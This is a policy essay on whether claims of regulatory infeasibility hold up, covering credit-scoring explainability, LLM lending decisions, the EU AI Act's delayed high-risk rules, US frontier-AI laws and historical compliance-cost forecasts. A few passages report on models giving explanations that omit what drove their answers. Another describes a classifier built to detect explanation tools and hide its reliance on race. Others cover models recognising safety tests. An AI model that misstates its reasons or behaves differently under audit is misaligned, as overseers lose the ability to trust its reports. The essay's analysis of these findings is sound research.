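These results show that COMPAS's complexity did not make it more accurate on this task. They are weaker evidence about complex models in general, because none of the predictions were good. About 45% of the Broward defendants were arrested again within two years, so always predicting "no arrest" would have been right about 55% of the time. When the available facts predict so little, a complex model can't be much more accurate than a simple one.

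In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 20 sets of tabular data. They tested seven kinds of readable additive model, which resemble scorecards with smooth curves in place of bands, against seven common machine-learning methods. After 68,500 runs they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But that same year Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, an opaque neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It beat the best earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. So the accuracy gap that Rudin called a myth in 2018 may be reopening for some kinds of structured data.

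Even a small gap in accuracy can matter to a large lender. If it judges a million applications a year, one percentage point means 10,000 more correct decisions. A lender could reasonably object to the cost of losing them, but the credit rules set no minimum accuracy, so they do not prevent it from using a simpler model.

Opaque methods have a much clearer advantage with photographs and ordinary text. Rudin acknowledges deep learning's large gains in computer vision, although she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Most lending decisions use tabular data, so that advantage mainly limits how far the lesson from credit extends to other fields, rather than weakening the lesson itself.

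### Explanations that misstate the model

Many companies prefer to keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an approximate one that a second method produces afterwards. Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of applicants may get a false one.

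An explanation can also predict a model's results well while giving the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in American data. A second model might reproduce most of the first model's predictions using race alone, and its explanation for a high-risk rating would be that the defendant is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake when it concluded from its own approximation that COMPAS depended on race.

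It can also be a mistake to assume that existing explanation tools are reliable. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real people on race alone, then tested it with two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP. These tools feed a model many artificially altered records and measure how its outputs change. The classifier detected the artificial records and applied a harmless rule to them, so the tools often reported that rule instead of race. An honest lender would not build such a system, but the experiment shows why a regulator shouldn't accept the output of these tools without checking it.

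Post-hoc methods can be useful for credit notices. When the research organisation FinRegLab tested commercial and free tools on lending models, some reliably identified the factors behind a refusal and others did not. A lender can test its own tool by changing the factors it names and checking whether the model's score moves as expected. Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, because running the altered application through the real model shows immediately whether the explanation is true.

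Companies also worry that people will use explanations to game the system. The applicant in the example could borrow from a relative, pay down her credit card to 59%, get the loan and run the card up again. The lender could make this harder by averaging her credit use over several months. If she really pays off the debt, she has become a better risk, and one purpose of the American law was to help people improve their credit. Gaming is a greater danger when a model relies on facts that are easy to fake and have little to do with repayment. An American notice reveals less than a counterfactual because it names the factors but not the thresholds.

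Opaque models can be vulnerable to data-entry errors, whether or not they are secret. Rudin points out that if clerks enter more than 130 answers for COMPAS and get each one wrong 1% of the time, most forms will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will have at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant could check his form much more easily if the model used only two facts about him.

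### When a language model makes the decision

A large language model can read a whole loan application, including the bank statements and covering letter, then write a decision and give reasons for it. The reasons usually sound sensible. But the model generates them the same way as any other text, and they may not describe what determined the decision.

Researchers have tested models' explanations by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models often switched to (A) and gave plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason step by step. Its researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured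 one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Both of those models are long out of date, and the written reasons newer ones generate may be more accurate. A lender would still need evidence about its own model, on applications like the ones it receives, before it could treat that model's written reasons as accurate.

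Counterfactual testing still works to some extent, because it uses the model's decisions and ignores what the model writes. In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. On average, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval.

A language model may give different answers to the same application, so the lender has to run each version many times and compare approval rates. The smallest change to a letter is also hard to define. Raising an income from $32,000 to $40,000 is a clear step, but an applicant's account of why she left her last job could change in thousands of ways.

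A lender can avoid most of this by giving the language model a narrower task. The model could extract the applicant's income and missed payments from payslips and bank statements, and a scorecard could make the decision. The reasons for a refusal would then come from the scorecard, although the applicant would still need a way to correct any figure the model misread.

If a lender wants the language model to weigh the whole file and decide by itself, it may be true that nobody can yet guarantee accurate reasons for a refusal. That is a good reason to do the research before using such a system for credit, but it does little to justify suspending the duty to explain, because the lender can still use a scorecard.

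### Complexity as a defence in American law

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acknowledged that some models make it difficult or even impossible to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It concluded that lenders may not use a model if it leaves them unable to give those reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said lenders using AI could not just tick items on the bureau's sample form if those items were not the real reasons.

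The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025 through CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which cancelled 67 guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The acting director wrote that the bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, that the bureau was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on the old documents. None of these reasons concerned whether lenders could explain their models. The notice did not discuss the two circulars individually, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

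The withdrawal changed the bureau's guidance and enforcement priorities, but it could not repeal the Act, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The detailed commentary on accuracy and scorecards also remains on the bureau's website. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) describes changes to other parts of it, such as the rules on indirect discrimination. A refused applicant can still sue a lender that withholds its reasons, and a judge could reject the complexity defence under the Act without relying on the circular.

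## Should the EU's high-risk AI rules wait for technical standards?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Stand-alone systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, and AI inside products covered by separate safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, from August 2027. Six days before the first deadline, an amending law came into force that postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

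The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay. Technical standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were all late, and complying without them could cost companies much more. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission had also cited delays in appointing the bodies that check products before sale, but none of these reasons is a lack of technology.

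### What a harmonised standard does

The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A harmonised standard would specify what a company should measure and how. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and companies can choose whether to use them.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if a system complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, and they carry the burden of proving otherwise. A company that uses its own method has to prove compliance itself. Companies can still comply without a standard, but proving it is less convenient.

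The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for ten areas, originally by 30 April 2025. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards service, still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity as drafts. The quality management standard was finished, and the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. That standard covers how a company organises its compliance work. The technical duties in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act still had no harmonised standard.

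In slides for the Council of the EU, the standards organisations explained that these standards are the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts were new to drafting. In October 2025 they tried to speed up by asking for small drafting groups of already active experts and allowing a draft to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well, according to the trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments on such a draft would have to wait for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

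The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself when the standards organisations miss their deadline and no standard is expected soon. These give the same presumption, although a company that departs from them must justify its alternative. For other product laws, the Council of the EU (2025) has treated them as a fallback when standards are missing or insufficient. But Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) points out in *Common Specifications* that the Commission would have to either ignore existing international standards or risk a copyright dispute by reproducing them.

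Guidelines are easier to produce than technical standards. Following them gives companies no presumption of conformity, but they explain how officials read the law. The Act required guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, and the Commission still had only a draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Commission was therefore responsible for some of the help that companies lacked.

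### Which duties could companies meet now?

The duties in Articles 9 to 15 differ a great deal in how much they depend on unsettled science.

| Duty | What companies can already do | What has no accepted measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | List foreseeable harms, reduce them, test, and repeat | How much risk to a fundamental right is acceptable |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Record where data came from and check it for errors and gaps | Which definition of fairness to apply |
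| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the design, data and tests | Very little |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically | Very little |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Give buyers instructions that state the system's purpose, limits and known errors | Some of the performance figures |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a person override or stop the system | Whether that person will notice mistakes |
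| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measure errors on realistic cases and apply ordinary security | Quality of open-ended text, and resistance to some attacks |

Documentation and logging are the clearest cases where existing methods are enough. For a system that identifies people at a distance, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked it. Programmers have built such logs for decades, yet the European logging standard was still a draft in July 2026. A late standard is therefore poor evidence that no method exists.

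Instructions for buyers are also routine. Article 13 requires information that helps explain a system's output, where applicable, and lenders already have ways to provide it for credit decisions.

Risk management is an established practice too. Medical device makers have had an international standard for it, ISO 14971, since 2000. The AI Act extends risk management to fundamental rights and requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. A device maker can weigh expected injuries against lives saved, but a recruitment software maker has no comparable way to decide how many qualified people its program may wrongly reject. A standard can set out a procedure for that decision, but somebody still has to judge what is acceptable.

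#### Biased data

International standards on data quality and on reducing unwanted bias already exist. The amending law also lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias before the high-risk duties begin, under strict safeguards. The difficulty is that reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017. For a model that flags borrowers as likely to default,

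F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

where F is the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, p is the share of the group who would default, V is the share of flagged people who would default, and M is the share of defaulters it misses.

Suppose that, in each of two groups, 80% of the people a lending model flags would default, and the model misses 25% of those who would default. If half of the first group would default, the model wrongly flags about 19% of that group's good borrowers. If a fifth of the second group would default, it wrongly flags about 5% of theirs. No research can make all three rates equal across the groups unless the groups default at the same rate or the model is perfect. Article 10 requires companies to examine their data for biases that are likely to cause discrimination and take appropriate measures against them, but it does not require all three rates to be equal.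 Companies can meet this requirement now, though two careful companies might make different choices.

#### Human supervisors

A stop button is easy to build, but the person in charge of it may trust the system too much. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

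This is a serious gap, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A company can test its human oversight by planting errors and counting how many the supervisors catch, but there is no agreed pass mark. In some uses the result may be so poor that the company should not rely on human oversight at all.

#### Accuracy and attacks

Accuracy is easy to measure when the right answer eventually becomes known, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. It is harder to measure for a system that writes summaries, because two good summaries can differ and a fluent one can contain a serious mistake. People can grade samples, but this is slow and graders disagree.

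Robustness against deliberate attacks is the least settled area. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, and they have no general defence. Article 15 of the Act requires only measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the lack of a general defence does not make compliance impossible. A company can limit who submits inputs, test its system against known attacks and keep a person in charge of important decisions. The lack of a standard matters more here than for logging, because companies and officials may honestly disagree about what is appropriate.

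### Marking AI-generated content

The Act also requires companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", so the rule allows for the limits of current methods.

One method attaches a signed record of a file's origin. It is simple and precise, but a screenshot removes it. Another is a watermark, a pattern in the content itself that people do not notice. For text, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a version in 2023 that works as follows:

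1. Before choosing each word, the program uses the previous word to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
2. It makes green words somewhat more likely.
3. A detector repeats the split and counts the green words.

Ordinary text should be about half green. The detector calculates

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

where T is the number of words and g the number of green ones. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. If 13 of 20 are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3, which would happen by chance about once in eleven. Short answers are therefore hard to mark, and rewriting a long one can erase the pattern. Google reported in 2024 that it had tried a related method on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot without a noticeable loss of quality.

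Companies can thus mark much of their output now, but a determined person can still remove the marks. The marking duty took effect almost on time. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the transparency rules began on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply. The Commission had proposed giving them until February 2027, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The EU has therefore put the marking duty into force despite its known technical weaknesses, while postponing the logging duty, which has hardly any.

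### The case for delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. One of their main arguments was legal certainty. A company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. It is reasonable for companies to want to know what "appropriate" means before they risk such fines, especially for oversight and robustness.

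Companies also fear paying for compliance twice. A firm might design its own tests in 2026 and find that the standard published a year later requires different ones. It would not have to switch, since the standard is optional, but its customers might insist. Following an existing standard does not always prevent this problem. The Commission says ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different goals from the quality management system the Act requires.

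Manufacturers also worry about having to satisfy both the AI Act and the law for their product. The Act already lets them combine much of this work. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council went further. They moved machinery largely to its own rules and told the Commission to identify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection. It makes some sense not to force manufacturers to build a procedure the Commission may soon waive.

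The strongest argument for waiting is the shortage of assessment bodies. Some products cannot go on sale until an independent body has checked them, so a company could be unable to sell a good product if no such body exists. Late standards make this worse. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards, but for high-risk AI it can do so only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. The amending law eases the shortage by letting bodies already approved under product laws assess AI for 18 months while they seek approval under the Act.

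However, this argument applies to only part of the postponement. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment. Companies that sell software for recruitment, credit or school admissions assess their own systems. Without national authorities, the rules would be harder to enforce, but these companies could still keep logs.

### The case against delay

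The amending law left the main technical duties almost unchanged. A company that could not say in August 2026 whether its system discriminated will have to answer much the same question in December 2027. Until then, people applying for jobs or loans go without the protection those duties would provide.

The delay will affect many systems for much longer than sixteen months. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that went on sale before the new deadline unless its design later changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new copies of the same system. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

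The EU's two data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, made a similar objection in a joint opinion in January 2026. They accepted that there were grounds for postponement, but worried about the effect on fundamental rights when the technology was changing so fast. According to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), they wanted to keep the timetable or, if that was not feasible, to make any delay as short as possible. In their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), they suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. This would have suited the evidence better than postponing everything, because documentation, logging and instructions did not need to wait for an agreed measure of robustness.

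Civil-society groups were more hostile. More than 120 organisations and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital changes in November 2025, calling it a rollback of fundamental rights. A year later, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society was urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

Critics also worry that postponement rewards slow drafting. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. If the law waits for the committee, a company that dislikes the law gains from every month of disagreement. The standards organisations' own explanation for the delay is plausible, so it would be unfair to infer that anyone stalled on purpose, but outsiders cannot easily check. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman,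 the EU's watchdog on maladministration, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission's first proposal would have strengthened this incentive by starting the duties only once standards and other support were available, or on a final date if they were not. The data protection authorities warned that a movable date would undermine legal certainty, and the final law has fixed dates. Companies may still expect another extension if the standards are late again.

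Legislators did not always think a standard was necessary. The same amending law bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose image generator can avoid the ban if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That wording is about as vague as Article 15, and companies had less than five months to prepare before the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

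### American state laws on frontier AI

Three American states have regulated the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models without waiting for technical standards. The laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Any company can write down its procedures, even weak ones, so this duty does not depend on a mature science of evaluation. It also guarantees little about safety, because a company can comply fully while using tests that would miss a dangerous ability.

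Reporting incidents is also mostly straightforward. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York allows 72 hours. A company needs no new research to report an injury or the theft of a model. But California also requires companies to report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The methods for detecting such deception and judging how much it matters are immature. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a safety test looked like a test, which makes good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret.

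Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can use ordinary methods to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results and followed its own rules for releasing a model. Judging whether those tests were good enough to rule out a catastrophe would require science that is still immature.

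An earlier California bill, SB 1047, depended much more on that science. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Some developers could have complied by holding back any model they had doubts about, but nobody had a reliable way to show which models were safe enough. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

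## How often are claims of infeasibility wrong, and why are they made?

Nobody has counted how often industries wrongly call a rule infeasible. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare a rule's predicted cost with its actual cost, although overestimating a cost is a different mistake from calling something impossible. Many of the forecasts were too high, and several industries met rules they had called unworkable. But researchers have checked only a few dozen rules, many of them chosen because they were controversial or easy to study.

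### Predicted and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with results for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

In an earlier draft covering 25 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give a fuller breakdown. They count a forecast as accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it or within the forecast's margin of error.

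| What regulators forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

A regulator can get a rule's total cost wrong even if it knows exactly what the equipment costs. Suppose it expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million altogether. If only 60 of them need the equipment, the total is $12 million. Pollution also falls by less than the regulator promised.

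For EPA and OSHA rules, one published study found that forecasts of unit cost were too low about as often as they were too high. The forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which let firms look for the cheapest way to cut emissions.

These figures cover regulators' forecasts, and there is less evidence about industry's. In 1980 the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with what firms later reported. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. For the car emission limits of the 1970s and early 1980s, Chen and colleagues found that each side's cost projections typically erred in its own favour. Regulators' were too low and carmakers' too high, with the carmakers further off.

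By 2011 there were at least ten surveys of this kind, and in every one most of the forecasts were too high. The surveys reuse some of the same cases, though, so their results are not independent. More recently, the EPA concluded that it had overestimated the cost of its 2011 limits on mercury from power plants. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) responds that people should take such forecasts seriously but with some skepticism, especially in the energy industry, where costs are unusually uncertain.

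### Workplace rules that industries called unworkable

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) comes closer to testing claims of infeasibility. The Office, a research agency of the US Congress, looked at what happened after OSHA adopted eight rules. Industry had argued that six of them would be unworkable because the technology was unavailable or the cost would close plants. The industries most affected met five of the six without great difficulty.

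| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (plastics) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Fewer leaks, better ventilation, new processes |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textiles) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Modern machinery |
| Lead, 1978 (lead recycling) | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by 1994 | Respirators and hygiene; air limit not met |
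| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | Better exhaust systems on sterilisers |
| Formaldehyde, 1987 (foundries) | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Resins containing less formaldehyde |
| Grain dust, 1987 (grain elevators and mills) | $41–69 million a year | Unknown | Regular cleaning and dust control |

The foundries are the clearest example of existing technology being enough to comply. OSHA had assumed they would install fans and enclosures to carry formaldehyde away from workers. Instead, most switched to resins that released less formaldehyde, which suppliers were already selling when OSHA wrote the rule. There is no evidence that more than a few foundries closed because of the rule.

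The lead recyclers, who melt down old batteries, had a much better case. OSHA gave them five years to cut lead in workplace air to a quarter of the previous limit. It was counting partly on a new type of furnace, but the only American recycler that used the furnace went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the price of lead collapsed, leaving companies with less money to invest. In 1994 the air in their plants still contained far more lead than the rule allowed, although the level in workers' blood had fallen markedly. Spending was low largely because the companies had not installed the equipment.

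Regulators also make infeasibility claims, and two of OSHA's were right. Some groups wanted a cotton dust limit for yarn mills twice as strict as the one OSHA adopted. OSHA said most mills could not meet the stricter limit most of the time, and research several years later found no new method that would have changed this. For ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, government scientists had recommended a limit of 0.1 parts per million. OSHA chose 1 part per million because instruments could not reliably measure much lower levels. That was correct in 1984, but scientists had demonstrated better instruments by 1987.

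### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC, the plastic in pipes and window frames, from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich announced that several workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. The legal limit on vinyl chloride in workplace air was then 500 parts per million. OSHA cut the limit to 50 as an emergency measure in April, and in October adopted a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

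Workers breathed in the gas when it leaked from pumps and valves, and when gas trapped in the finished resin later escaped. The worst exposures came when workers climbed into the reactors, the large vessels where the gas turns into plastic, to scrape residue off the walls.

Companies said the limit would greatly increase their costs and threaten the survival of most plants. OSHA's consultant estimated the cost at about $1 billion, including the replacement of lost production capacity. The consultant's and the industry's estimates both arrived after the public hearings, so outsiders had little chance to challenge them. OSHA adopted the limit anyway, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, it gave companies up to seven years to install the necessary equipment. Where equipment could not reduce exposure enough, workers could wear respirators.

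The industry complied in about 18 months, at roughly a quarter of the predicted cost. It lost some production capacity but showed little sign of financial strain. Companies stopped leaks, improved ventilation, automated some of the work and redesigned their reactors. Within a year of the rule, one process for stripping leftover gas from the resin was in commercial use. New production methods also removed most of the need for workers to climb into reactors, and the companies that developed these methods earned money by licensing them.

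This case, often cited as proof that industries exaggerate the difficulty of complying, is strong evidence that the companies were wrong about the cost and the time they needed, but weaker evidence that they already had a sufficient method. OSHA had identified most of the measures before adopting the rule. However, the Office of Technology Assessment found no field evidence from 1974 of how a plant could reach 1 part per million, and the stripping process came later, so an engineer could have honestly doubted that the known measures would be enough. The case resembles the catalytic converter in 1973 more than the low-formaldehyde resins, because the limit was a technology-forcing standard that worked unusually well.

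### Why these comparisons can mislead

People are more likely to remember very inaccurate forecasts than slightly inaccurate ones. In the early 1970s, officials setting a limit for the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle had an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took steps to protect their herds, and only three cows had to be destroyed. Few people would have written about the estimate if the actual number had been 16,000.

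The researchers' samples had similar problems. The Office of Technology Assessment says its eight rules include disproportionately many controversial ones and may not be representative. Even if its six disputed rules had been a random sample, five wrong claims out of six would be statistically compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. Harrington and colleagues could include only rules that somebody had already studied in detail, and they note that economists especially like studying tradable permits and similar incentives. Rules using such incentives made up eight of the 25 in their draft, and regulators had overestimated the cost of at least seven of those eight.

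Critics of regulation collect examples too. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 cases in which a government had allegedly regulated a harmless activity, and confirmed the allegation in four. Those cases were about harm rather than feasibility, but the result is a good reason to check any list of an opponent's mistakes.

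Rules also often change after the forecast, which makes the forecast harder to judge. In 1997 Richard Morgenstern and Marc Landy examined twelve rules and found that officials had made cost-saving changes to all of them during drafting. If an industry predicts that a strict proposal will cost $500 million, and the government adopts a weaker version that costs $200 million, the prediction may have been right.

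A claim of infeasibility can be true when it is made and look foolish later. In 1986, a company could truthfully say that it could not buy HFC-134a, a substitute for one of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, because nobody had a commercial process for making it. After 1991, most new American cars used HFC-134a in their air conditioners.

Costs can also be low because firms do not fully comply with the rule. Steel companies spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 limits for coke ovens, mainly because many had not fully complied. Some firms cheat. *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025) models carmakers that prefer to develop compliant technology but may use a device to cheat, depending on how well their research went, how regulators monitor them and how much compliance costs. Researchers who took such a firm's spending at face value would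 underestimate the cost of compliance.

Some official forecasts of compliance costs are deliberately high. OSHA has to defend its findings in court, so it usually bases its estimates on proven equipment, even when it suspects that firms will find something cheaper. Its estimates are therefore closer to the price of one method that should work than to a prediction of what firms will spend.

The most important limitation is that these studies mostly cover costs. A company that predicts a cost of $1 billion and spends $250 million has made a large mistake, but it may never have said that compliance was technically impossible. Policymakers therefore have good reason to question an industry's cost estimates, but they can't tell from these studies how much to discount its claims of infeasibility.

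### When a false claim pays

Suppose a firm knows that it can meet a proposed rule, but tells the government that more research is needed first. If the claim delays the rule by a year, the firm gains when

S − R > p × F

where S is what it saves by not complying that year, R is what it spends on research to support the claim, p is the chance that somebody exposes the claim as false, and F is the penalty if that happens. The penalty can include fines, lost sales and damage to the firm's reputation.

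Suppose a firm falsely claims that it can't meet a regulation, and this delays the regulation by a year. The delay saves the firm $100 million, the research costs it $5 million, and there is a 20% chance that it is exposed and penalized $200 million. The firm gains 100 − 5 = $95 million from the delay and expects to lose 0.2 × 200 = $40 million in penalties, so the claim is worth $55 million. The claim loses money only if the chance of exposure exceeds 95/200, or 47.5%. If the delay lasts two years, the saving and the research spending double but the expected penalty doesn't change, so the claim is worth 190 − 40 = $150 million.

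Firms often face no formal penalty for wrongly predicting that a rule is infeasible, and a deliberately false prediction is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. If a firm risks nothing by making the claim and a year's delay is worth $100 million to it, spending $5 million on research is profitable on average whenever the research has more than a 5% chance of securing that delay. The research may also be useful to the firm, which would reduce the net cost of seeking a delay.

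A single rival with a working product can reverse this result. The regulator can test the product, so the chance of exposure might rise to 80%. The expected penalty is then $160 million, and the firm has an expected loss of $65 million from making the claim. The government is also less likely to grant a delay. If the rule takes effect on time, a firm that said compliance was impossible may have no compliant product to sell.

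This protection disappears if all the firms agree to say the same thing, which is why the 1969 antitrust settlement with the carmakers restricted joint statements about feasibility.

#### How a claim can become true

A firm can benefit from infeasibility without lying, by doing too little research and then truthfully reporting that it is not ready. Kleit (1988) analyses this problem in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*. If firms have not made the necessary investment by the deadline, enforcing the rule can be very costly for society, so the threat to enforce it is weak.

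In an invented example, a regulator announces a pollution limit that would benefit the public by $300 million a year. If the industry does the research, compliance will cost $200 million a year. If it does not, the only available method will cost $500 million a year. The regulator can still change the limit when the deadline arrives.

- If the industry has done the research, enforcing the limit produces a net benefit of 300 − 200 = $100 million a year. The regulator enforces it, and the industry pays.
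- If the industry has not done the research, enforcing the limit produces a net loss of 500 − 300 = $200 million a year. A regulator that cares about the public relaxes it, and the industry pays nothing.

The industry is better off if it does no research. It would do the research if it believed the regulator would enforce the limit regardless, but a regulator can rarely commit itself or its successors to that.

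*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applies game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, to this relationship between carmakers and regulators. In Yao's model, the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry is capable of inventing. An industry that decides its research spending jointly then has an incentive to spend too little. When the results are poor, the regulator cannot easily tell whether the problem was hard or the industry made little effort. Chrysler's low research spending before the 1973 hearings raised this doubt.

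*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) adds competition to this kind of model. A firm that can comply more cheaply than its rivals may want a strict rule, because the rule raises their costs more than its own. In Puller's model, that motive can offset the incentive to hold back research. A regulator who is free to tighten the standard can even get more clean technology than one who commits to a standard in advance, because a successful inventor can hope for a rule that hurts its competitors.

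Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy standards. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool was using regulation to gain an advantage. A firm in Whirlpool's position has its own reason to exaggerate how easily other firms could comply. It may also own the only good method of complying. The oil company Unocal encouraged California to adopt cleaner petrol standards while seeking patents that would let it charge other refiners for meeting them. The Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading the state, and in 2005 Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents.

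### Why honest experts get it wrong

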